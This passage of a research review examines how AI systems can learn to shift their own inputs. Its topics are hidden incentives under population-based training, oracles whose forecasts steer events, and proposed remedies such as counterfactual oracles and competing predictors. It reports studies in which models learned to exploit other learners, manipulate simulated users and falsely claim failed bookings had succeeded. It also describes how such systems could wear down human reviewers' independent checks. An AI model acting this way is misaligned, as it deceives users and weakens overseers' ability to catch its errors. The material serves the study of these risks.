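Part of this could be faster learning, since a more accurate recommender shows readers what they like sooner. It is fairer to compare learners of equal accuracy. Below about 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. Krueger and colleagues take this to suggest that only relatively strong learners can exploit the incentive. If that were true of AI systems generally, tests on weak versions would miss behaviour that appeared only in later, stronger ones. But the evidence is one pattern in one simulation, which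 used a network with a single layer of 100 hidden units.

The designers programmed the simulated readers to change under any recommender, so the experiment can't show that real readers do. It shows that the training method affected how fast and how far the simulated readers changed. The method had this effect only if the reader types were about equally common at first and the readership shifted faster than the readers' interests. The authors conjecture that when interests change too abruptly, there is no steady advantage for copying to reinforce.

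### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, in which N learners share N copies of the environment and move to a different copy after every step, in a fixed rotation. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection. A learner that gives up reward to improve conditions in one copy has moved to another copy by the time the improvement arrives.

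Suppose one cooperator joins a rotation of defectors in the game. It enters a copy where the last occupant defected, so it earns −1. The defector that follows it into that copy earns 1/2, and the other defectors earn −1/2. Selection then removes the cooperator and duplicates the defector that benefited from it.

Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and it stopped Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

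The technique didn't work in the recommender. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the shift. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the news service start with the same readers, but those readers change in different ways, so predictions that suit one copy become wrong for another. The technique needs environments that stay alike and do not affect each other. A superintelligence that runs a country's health service has only one such environment, and even if it worked region by region, patients, staff and diseases would move between the regions.

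### Which variables are worth controlling?

Designers can look for some of these incentives before training. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents an agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (the score it maximises) and other variables, with arrows showing what directly affects what.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is a means of raising its utility. To make this exact, they ask what would happen if only the decision's effect on X could change. Let X_d be the value that X would take under some alternative decision d, and let U(X_d) be the utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision otherwise stayed in place. The incentive exists if, given what the agent observes, every optimal policy satisfies:

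average of U(X_d) ≠ average of U

In a recommender, for instance, U(X_d) could be the number of clicks an ordinary article gets from a reader after a political article has changed that reader's opinions. If this differs from the usual number of clicks, influencing the reader's opinions is useful to the recommender.

Everitt and his co-authors proved that, for an agent that makes a single decision, a control incentive on X is possible exactly when the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through X to the utility. The recommender's choice of posts affects the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so the chain exists. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the recommender can't change them, so it has no control incentive on them.

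One proposal is to change the recommender's score so that changing the user's opinions no longer improves it. A separate model predicts how many clicks each post would get from the user as they originally were, and the recommender maximises these predicted clicks instead of real ones. The separate model must itself be free of the recommender's influence on users, which might mean training it on posts that users saw individually, before any series of posts had affected them.

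Krueger and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis finds incentives that are present, whereas they ask which incentives a learning method reveals. The two approaches can be combined if the diagram includes the training procedure. For a myopic agent in the game, no causal chain runs from the current move through the next state to the current reward. But population-based training scores agents by their reward on the last step of an interval, and the move just before that step does affect that reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that different algorithms and ways of training can lead to different diagrams.

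The theorem describes only optimal policies, and a learner's policy may not be optimal. In the Q-learning result, the myopic agent's optimal policy was to defect, but it cooperated because it had misjudged the value of its actions. So even when a diagram of this kind rules out a reason to influence X, a learner can still behave as if it had one. It can also change X as a side effect.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't compare how strong different incentives are, requires knowledge of the causal relationships, and has difficulty with relationships that change over time. The first limitation matters more for a system with very broad tasks. A recommender's decisions affect clicks through only a few variables. A system running a health service affects its results through almost everything, including the ministry's staffing, doctors' training and the public's idea of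 good health. The diagram would flag all of these without showing which the system is likely to exploit.

### Do language models learn to do this?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Krueger's tests on a language model. The closest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, cover parts of the question.

Reinforcement learning over many steps gives an agent an obvious incentive to change its conditions within a single attempt at a task, or *episode*, when doing so raises its total reward. *MONA* (2025), a paper on short-sighted training, explains that ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the discounted sum of present and future rewards. Developers of tool-using language models often score a whole attempt once, at the end. If an agent can raise that score by first changing the files it will work on later, the training method is designed to find that strategy.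 Such changes are usually welcome, as when an agent installs a missing program before it starts.

An incentive may stay hidden if it concerns effects that outlast the episode, such as changes in the user, the next task or the data for the next model. If every training episode starts from a fresh copy of the environment, these incentives are absent during training, but they can appear in use, where nobody resets the world between tasks.

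In the experiment closest to Krueger's tests, effects carry over between episodes by design. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small language models, based on Google's gemma-2-2b, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. When both models updated after every episode to increase their own reward, both learned to defect and earned 1.00 a round. The researchers then made one model a "shaper", which received a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, to increase its total reward over all five. Its opponent still updated after each episode, so the shaper's moves could affect what the opponent learned.

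The shaper earned 3.96 a round and its opponent 0.10. Early in training, the shaper reduced its cooperation, then held it steady, which kept the opponent cooperating. Finally, the shaper cooperated even less, until it was exploiting the opponent almost completely. Giving a model the extra information without the longer scoring period did not produce the effect. This matches Krueger's finding that an outer procedure led to cooperation only when it counted more than one step. The result also adds to the theory of retraining, because the opponent was vulnerable as a result of adapting to the latest data and did worse than a permanent defector would have done.

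Garcia Segura and colleagues deliberately trained the shaper to get this result. Their experiment shows that a language model can learn to benefit from changing another learner, and the same method can benefit both learners. In a stag hunt, where two players do best if they coordinate on the riskier choice, a shaper raised both players' rewards from 1.30 to 3.96. Researchers have yet to test whether such an incentive would emerge unnoticed from a routine change in training. The models were also very small by current standards, and they couldn't persuade or negotiate because they could only choose between two moves with a single word fragment.

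Longer tasks may also give systems the ability to pursue incentives once training reveals them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must learn how its actions change the world to reliably achieve goals with several stages, but not to be optimal for immediate results. A myopically trained language model may still have acquired such knowledge from text. The agents in Krueger's game needed no knowledge of the world to pursue incentives, since each was a single adjustable number and selection produced the behavior.

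In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied population-based training to groups of eight language models learning puzzles, mathematics and office tasks. They describe the method as little used for language models so far. Developers have good practical reasons to adopt it, since it can help make up for poor settings. On one set of puzzles, models that started with such settings averaged 76.4% with the method and 40.9% without it, but with well-chosen settings the difference was only about two points.

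Their experiments did not test for hidden incentives. The researchers scored each model on a fixed set of validation tasks, which no model could make easier through its earlier actions. Their population of eight models was also small compared with those in Krueger's unit tests, which had up to 1,000 learners. The same method would be riskier if developers selected models by their results with real users, because one model's users might have become easier to please in the months before the comparison.

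Developers can create such an outer loop without any special algorithm, by comparing deployed systems and keeping the best. Suppose a government runs a copy of the health service's system in each of ten regions. Each region has its own review board, and each copy has slightly different habits. Every year, the government replaces the copy whose plans are approved least often with a duplicate of the one whose plans are approved most often. In one region, the board still has its own statisticians and approves 87 of 100 plans. In another, the system's habits have led the board to stop commissioning its own analyses, and it approves all 100. The government would spread those habits to the other regions, even if it had trained every copy to care only about the plan in front of it.

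*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes that models increasingly generate training data, evaluate intermediate versions and steer training runs for their successors. It suggests that a model might have reason to reproduce itself in a successor it regards as another self. This influence does not necessarily grow with each generation. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a relatively small amount of real data is enough to stabilise repeated training on text that earlier models wrote. But that result concerns what a model learns from a given mixture of data, and a model that evaluates candidates to replace it also affects which one is chosen.

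## Can a system that only predicts influence events?

Some researchers have proposed making a superintelligence safe by only letting it answer questions. This *oracle AI* would forecast whether a drug will work or a bank will fail, and people would decide what to do. It would control no robots or government agencies. But people act on forecasts, and they will rely on an oracle more as it proves more reliable. An oracle that everyone trusted could shift its own distribution a great deal just by publishing answers.

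Developers could train an oracle with a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects the best score when it reports the probability it believes. Squared error and log loss have this property. However, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the property can fail when the forecast affects the event.

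### A false forecast can score best

Suppose drivers who expect a fuel shortage fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. If the oracle publishes a probability p of a shortage, the true chance becomes q = 0.2 + 0.5p. Only a forecast of 40% matches the chance it produces, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

The expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², or q − 2pq + p². Substituting 0.2 + 0.5p for q gives 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest when p is 0. The oracle therefore scores best by announcing that a shortage is impossible, even though the chance of one is then 20%.

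As with the biased coin, the false forecast wins by making the event easier to predict. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give formulas for the two parts of squared error, the forecast's inaccuracy, (p − q)², and the event's randomness, q(1 − q):

| Forecast | True chance | Inaccuracy | Randomness | Total loss |
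|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Announcing 0% costs 0.04 in inaccuracy but saves 0.08 in randomness.

This false forecast calms drivers and halves the risk of a shortage, so they might even welcome it, but the score doesn't depend on whether shortages are bad. If the background risk were ten points higher, making the true chance 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected loss would be 0.3 − 0.1p and the best-scoring forecast would be 100%, which would set off a panic. The chance of a shortage would then be 80%, compared with 60% after a self-consistent forecast.

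Log loss makes the problem milder. It infinitely penalizes a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so in the original example the best-scoring forecast is about 18%, when the true chance is about 29%.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the true probability gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that when forecasts do have influence, false forecasts can score best under every such rule. They also show that if the world's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from making it. This second result leaves aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

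For yes-or-no questions scored by squared error, they show that the gap between forecast and truth is at most the sensitivity times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the fuel example, the bound is 0.5 × 50 = 25 percentage points and the actual gap is 20. They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the truth, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

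### Calm or collapse

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a bank. Suppose the chance of a run is 5% if the oracle forecasts a probability below one half, and 95% otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are then both accurate, and both have an expected squared error of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. An oracle that chose its forecasts only for accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely.

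A slight asymmetry would break the tie, whatever the effect on people's savings. If forecasting a run made one 97% likely, the self-consistent forecast of collapse would have a loss of only 0.029. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, and prove that a strictly proper scoring rule always ranks one of the extremes highest. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) cites the worst case from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023), which is that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

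### What an oracle needs to exploit its influence

An oracle won't necessarily give a false forecast just because that forecast would score well. To exploit its influence deliberately, the oracle has to represent how its forecast changes the event. Its training, or its way of choosing answers, also has to favour forecasts that bring about more predictable events.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) dramatises the disagreement over whether a company's general prediction machine would influence events. One view is that the machine only corrects its errors against what happened, so nothing would lead it to steer events. But correction reinforces forecasts that come true because they were announced and removes those that fail because they were announced, so self-fulfilling forecasts can survive even if nobody designed the machine to seek them.

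In the fuel example, where the forecast ends up depends on the learning method. An oracle that starts at 0% and updates to the latest observed frequency moves to 20%, 30%, 35% and eventually 40%. Ordinary gradient training moves in the same direction, because each update treats the outcome as fixed and moves the forecast towards it. Another method might try slightly different forecasts and reinforce whichever scored better. Because lower forecasts score better in this example, that method would push the forecast from 40% down to 0%.

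Oesterheld and colleagues place standard reinforcement-learning techniques in this second group. One example is *policy gradients*, which reinforce outputs in proportion to their scores. Reinforcement learning can therefore reward influence when people read the forecasts before the event. It doesn't reward influence if developers use questions whose outcomes were settled before training, since no forecast can change those outcomes.

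That precaution covers training but not everything the model does later. Hudson lists several ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if it was never trained through the effects of its forecasts. It might search possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers might select among models by their results, which can reveal hidden incentives. Or a model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unwanted way once it is in use and recognises that it can affect outcomes. Hudson doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

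An oracle may not need an accurate model of itself to make self-fulfilling forecasts. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, a forum reply to Demski, John_Maxwell (2019) imagines a predictor that models most of the world coarsely and adds detail only where this improves accuracy. It might never work out that it is the machine whose forecasts it reads about. But his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, warns that a belief in highly accurate predictors could itself lead to self-fulfilling forecasts. If the oracle has learned only that the machine's forecasts usually come true, almost any forecast it considers publishing might look likely to be right.

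Influence can also build up without a self-model. Suppose an app predicts whether each diner will go to restaurant A or B, and everyone follows the prediction except for 1% of those predicted to choose A, who go to B. Each week, the app predicts B for the same share of diners as went there the week before. Starting from zero, B's share reaches 63% after 100 weeks and 99% after about 460. The app has no preference between the restaurants and never compares possible futures, yet its predictions eventually move nearly all diners from A to B.

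*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats this uncertainty about motives partly as an opportunity. If a language model is just a predictor, people could get useful work from it by choosing what its predictions assume, for example by asking it to continue a research paper from a world where alignment research had gone well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* also identifies a danger that does not depend on any incentive to influence events. The model may predict that an AI probably wrote the research paper, and if it predicts that the AI was malicious, an accurate continuation would contain whatever that AI would have written.

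### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Much of the earlier work on oracles tried to remove the incentive by having them predict worlds they cannot influence. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke describe a *counterfactual oracle*. For each question, a random device determines whether the oracle's answer is hidden. Nobody reads a hidden answer, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. If the answer is released, people can use it, but it is not scored.

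An oracle that maximises its score on the current question then gains nothing from affecting readers, because only answers that nobody reads are scored. This holds only if those answers stay hidden and the oracle doesn't accept a worse score now to get better ones later. A machine must also be able to mark the answers without human help.

The oracle predicts what would happen if no forecast were published. If the chance of a fuel shortage without a forecast is 30%, the oracle reports 30%, and publishing that figure raises the chance to 35%. The gap could be much larger if the forecast leads authorities to act, as in the epidemic example. Such a forecast is useful as a warning, but it doesn't predict what will happen once people have seen it.

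The design could work badly for an oracle that people have relied on for years. Suppose depositors wait for its forecast every morning, and a morning without one frightens them into withdrawing their money. The correct answer for a morning without a forecast is then a 95% chance of a run. When the oracle publishes that answer on an ordinary morning, it causes a run that a forecast of 5% would have prevented. The oracle has no incentive to manipulate anyone here, but depositors panic without a forecast because they have come to rely on it.

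Hiding answers also forces a trade-off between how much the oracle learns and how many forecasts people receive. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle learns from only 1% of its questions, and if it hides half, people lose half of the forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rorke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of permitted answers. This limits how much a message can contain, but an oracle with only two permitted answers can still determine whether a bank survives.

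### Changing the score

Another approach is to let people read every forecast but choose a scoring rule that rewards accuracy more than influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions with a known limit on how much a change in the forecast can change the event's probability, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true chance as desired. They use rules in which the reward for accuracy grows exponentially with the forecast. Under one such rule, the best-scoring forecast in the fuel example is 42%, and the true chance is 41%.

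To keep the error within one percentage point at a sensitivity of 0.5, the rule has to punish a small mistake near a forecast of two-thirds about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near one-half. Training with this rule might therefore do little to make a model's forecasts accurate near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the forecast's influence is small, the remaining error grows at least in proportion to that influence.

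Accuracy also doesn't determine which true forecast the oracle gives. In the bank example, the exponential rule ranks 95% above 5% because it rewards accuracy more at high forecasts. The mirror image of the rule would rank 5% above 95%, favouring calm. A developer who knew which outcome was better could choose the rule that favours it, but would then be using the score to steer events.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs scoring rules that discourage manipulation, using a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Chan's analysis covers yes-or-no questions and particular forms of influence.

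Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for easy events directly by estimating the randomness and subtracting it from the loss. Suppose the oracle announces 0% in 100 similar regions and 20 have shortages. The estimated inaccuracy is:

(0.2 − 0)² − (0.2 × 0.8)/99 ≈ 0.038

The fraction corrects for chance variation in the observed frequency. On average, this method gives a penalty of 0.04 for a forecast of 0% and no penalty for a forecast of 40%, so the self-consistent forecast now scores best.

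The correction needs at least two independent outcomes under the same conditions, and nobody can repeat a country's banking crisis to measure how random it was. Even where repetition is possible, forecasts of 5% and 95% for a bank run both receive an average penalty of zero, so the correction removes the incentive to make the future more predictable without adding one to make it better.

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer training that treats each outcome as fixed, because it tends to produce self-consistent forecasts without favouring those that score best. In the bank example, an oracle would settle at 5% if it started below one half and at 95% if it started above. This is safer than having an oracle search for the most predictable future, but what happens to depositors still depends on where training happened to start.

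### A forecast for every choice

An oracle could instead forecast what would happen under each possible response. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it forecasts temperatures for several pollution scenarios. If a forecast affects an event only through one decision, a forecast conditional on that decision has no further influence on the event. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when its stated conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome.

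Blocking every route is difficult in practice. A bank might forecast default separately for each interest rate, which would account for the harm done by higher rates. But as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, customers also change their financial behaviour in response to the model, which invalidates the patterns it learned.

Even when a conditional forecast has a correct answer, the oracle may score better by giving a false answer. Suppose treatment A cures half of patients and treatment B cures a quarter, and a patient will choose whichever has the higher forecast. With accurate forecasts, the patient chooses A, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle reports only 20% for A, the patient chooses B and the expected error falls to 0.19, because B's failure is easier to predict. The patient never tries A, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues,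 building on earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, prove that because of this kind of problem, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee accurate forecasts in general.

The health ministry could face the same problem if it used an oracle to choose between plans. As long as it kept its own statisticians, they might notice that a good plan had received a suspiciously low forecast. Without them, the ministry would adopt the other plan and see the oracle's forecast for that plan come true.

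A decision-maker could make every forecast testable by sometimes choosing at random, but it would have to be willing to occasionally take even catastrophic options. It could instead reward the oracle for how well the chosen action turns out. This ties the oracle's score to the patient's recovery, but it also gives the oracle a goal in the world, which the proposal was meant to avoid. This approach also requires a precise measure of what people value, and Hudson warns that it can fail if the outcomes change those values or people's ability to report them honestly.

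### Setting two oracles against each other

Hudson proposes having at least two predictors compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Steering towards an outcome that is easier to predict improves every predictor's accuracy, so it gives none of them an advantage.

Suppose both predictors falsely report 20% for treatment A and 25% for B, and the patient believes the more hopeful forecast for each treatment. If one predictor switches to the true figure of 50% for A, the patient chooses A. The truthful predictor then has an expected error of 0.25 against its rival's 0.34, so it gains 0.09 by reporting the truth.

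Hudson proves that with two or more predictors and this way of choosing, every equilibrium leads to the action the decision-maker would prefer if fully informed. In an equilibrium, no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own forecast. All predictors then forecast the results of the chosen action accurately, though their forecasts for other actions may be wrong. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can give this guarantee. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce honest conditional forecasts by accident.

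The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Two copies of a superintelligence may have nearly the same information, but they may also share the same mistakes, which competition between them would not expose. The guarantee also covers only predictors that care solely about their scores in the contest. If both copies cared about something else, each could accept a draw and give the same false forecast.

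Another weakness is that the list of actions may be incomplete. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks a predictor which restaurant to choose but not which meal, which leaves the predictor free to influence what the professor orders. Efficient search can handle a very long list of actions, but people still have to know what to put on it. When a superintelligence publishes a forecast, millions of readers may respond in ways that nobody listed.

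Making predictors compete over ordinary forecasts, without listing actions, works in the fuel example but fails badly in the bank example. In the fuel example, if the public sees the average of two forecasts, each predictor's best forecast is exactly 40%. In the bank example, when both predictors forecast 5%, either can switch to 95%, raise the average to 50%, cause the run and beat its rival by 0.81. Hudson's theorem doesn't cover this case, because depositors respond to the forecast itself and nobody chooses among actions with separate forecasts.

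Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately using training that rewarded influence. Without competition, models became more accurate about the actions they steered towards. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, faster than removing the reward for influence did. This is encouraging evidence about training methods, but the simulated decision-maker had fixed preferences and a complete list of options.

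### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose a more thorough separation between predicting and acting. Their *Scientist AI* is meant to explain the world without having goals in it. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty.

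If developers achieved this, the system would report what its theories imply rather than compare the scores of possible answers, so it would not choose a false forecast of 0% for a fuel shortage. That would deal with deliberate manipulation, but it would help less with the bank, where the chance of a run depends on which forecast the system publishes. Better theories would show more clearly that 5% and 95% would each be correct if published, but they wouldn't give the system a reason to choose one.

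The operators could ask for the chance of a bank run if nobody reads the answer, or for the chance given each way the depositors might respond. The first question has the same weakness as a counterfactual oracle, and the second requires the operators to know which responses matter. The system also has to remain without goals throughout training. If developers choose between versions by the accuracy of their published forecasts, they could still reward influence over events.

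Bengio and co-authors also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents, blocking actions that it predicts are too likely to cause harm. Its forecasts would then directly determine which actions are allowed. If it underestimated a danger, the resulting harm could reveal the mistake, but if it overestimated one, the agent would never take the action and nobody would see that it was safe, just as the patient never learned how well treatment A worked. Operators could look for such errors by testing blocked actions in a simulation or on a small scale, but they would need another way to judge which ones were safe enough to try.

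## Do AI systems already change the people who use them?

The drivers who fill their tanks after a forecast and the depositors who panic when no forecast is given are hypothetical. Only experiments and usage records can show how strongly real people react to AI systems, and many of the largest experiments are about social media.

A study of the whole feedback loop would have to test whether a system changed people, whether that change affected the system's later input, for example through what people clicked or wrote, and whether the system scored better as a result. Most studies measure only whether people changed, so they can't show whether changing people improves a system's score.

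### Angry posts and colder feelings

Social media platforms rank posts by predicting which ones a user will like, share, reply to or linger on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological one. For each of 806 users, they collected the ten posts that the algorithm ranked first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the posts, shown in random order.

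The algorithm's posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the opposing political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17 standard deviations, which is roughly a move from the 50th to the 57th percentile. But these are reactions to a post someone has just read, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether such effects last. Trivedi and colleagues cite the study to support an unqualified claim that engagement-based recommenders produce polarisation, which the study does not establish.

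Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found a change in affective polarization that was still there the day after their experiment on 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) ended. A language model identified posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for political violence. For a week, the researchers' software moved these posts down some users' feeds, which cut exposure by 91%, and added more of them to other users' feeds, which raised it by 23%.

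Users then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more gave ratings 2.5 points colder. Anger and sadness also changed, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but only in surveys that appeared in the feed.

The longest of these experiments lasted six months, around the 2024 US presidential election. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives favoured posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and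 towards the other by 1.5 points out of 100. The wider polarisation index fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. Support for partisan violence, news knowledge and well-being did not measurably change.

So feeds change people a little, at least when researchers choose the direction. Neither experiment shows that a platform gains from making its users more hostile. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. In the six-month study, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. If X had depended on polarising content to hold attention, people should have spent less time there when that content was reduced.

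That comparison still mixes two effects. A calmer feed might be less engaging right away, and users who have become calmer might be easier or harder to keep engaged a month later. Neither team separated these effects or reported whether the platforms' algorithms selected different posts for users whose feelings had changed. Stray and colleagues do cite related experiments in which less polarised users liked and shared less polarising material.

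### Why switching it off may show nothing

Other experiments found little or no effect on attitudes. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) manipulated video recommendations to imitate the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics blame for extremism, and found limited effects (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Participants used a custom-built site modelled on YouTube and, according to the University of Pennsylvania, watched for an average of 23 minutes. The study is good evidence against algorithms quickly converting people to new views, but weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

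During the 2020 US election, researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023).

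*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed algorithm influences its users' politics. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 people to one or the other and paid them to use it for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of the political attitudes measured, but switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party identification and feelings towards the parties stayed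 the same.

The accounts people follow may explain this. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more of the conservative activists whose posts the algorithm promoted. Users who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of what it had introduced them to.

This study comes closest of the recommender studies to showing the feedback loop. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common than in the feeds of people who had never switched. An algorithmic feed also draws partly on the accounts users follow, so changes in whom they followed became part of its later input.

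Engagement also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations. But posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed, and showing people more popular posts could raise engagement even if nobody changed. The experiment doesn't show that engagement on X rose because users' opinions had changed.

The asymmetry also needs caution, because only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. Users have to actively choose that feed on X, and people who do so may respond differently. The feed data come from a small subset who installed a browser extension. Still, if the explanation is right, removing a system is a poor way to measure its effects. The situation would resemble the worlds with memory that Brown and colleagues modelled, where the effects of a deployed model outlast the model. If a government suspended the health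 service's system for two months and found the ministry no more independent, it could not conclude that the system had never weakened the ministry's independence.

### Borrowed judgements and borrowed words

Unlike a feed, which selects what other people wrote, a chatbot writes the material itself and can reply to the user. In 2024, the psychologists Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot reported experiments on how people adopt an AI system's biases. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more happy or more sad. They chose sad slightly more often, 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

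Exaggerating a bias can make a predictor more accurate. If people call pictures with little usable information sad 53% of the time, a predictor that always answers "sad" is right 53% of the time, while one that answers "sad" at random in 53% of cases is right just over 50% of the time. New participants who saw the network's answers became more biased, and their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%. They changed their answer roughly a third of the time when the network disagreed with them, but only about a tenth of the time when another person did. An accurate algorithm improved people's judgements, so people moved towards the system's answers whether those were biased or accurate.

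In this experiment, a network learned a bias from one group of people and passed on a stronger version to a second group. The researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they did not test a complete feedback loop. The network also received no reward for changing anyone.

Chatbots may already be changing how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in a study they extended in 2025, examined transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words typical of ChatGPT's writing, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. The transcripts don't show how each speaker came to use them. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had drafted, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues who had never used one. The recordings could end up in training data for later models,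 but the researchers did not trace whether they had, or whether any model benefited.

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that such a loop could entrench beliefs as well as vocabulary. Under their "lock-in hypothesis", models learn what people believe, repeat it back to them with added confidence, and then learn from the people they have influenced. In simulations with language models, this process reduced the diversity of beliefs and could leave a group stuck on a false belief. In records of conversations with ChatGPT, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out, and stayed lower.

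The drop fits the hypothesis, but it could also occur because a new version attracts different users or different kinds of task. That would be a covariate shift, with no change in any individual's beliefs. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people across a release, preferably with some of them kept on the old version.

There is stronger evidence that AI can change people's minds when someone gives it that task. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Getting people to donate is a more demanding test of persuasion than changing their answers on a survey. But the researchers gave the systems the goal of persuading people, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would lead a system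 to do this unasked.

### Training on approval

Ordinary training may give models an incentive to change their users. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's replies and then train the model to produce replies that score well. A model can earn approval by answering better, by telling people what they want to hear, or by making them easier to please, through dependence or flattery that raises their opinion of its later answers. Training rewards making people easier to please only if the score covers a period after they have changed. It can reward flattery sooner, because flattery can earn a good rating immediately.

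In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. One booking assistant, for example, learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Other models encouraged harmful choices that a user was already inclined to make.

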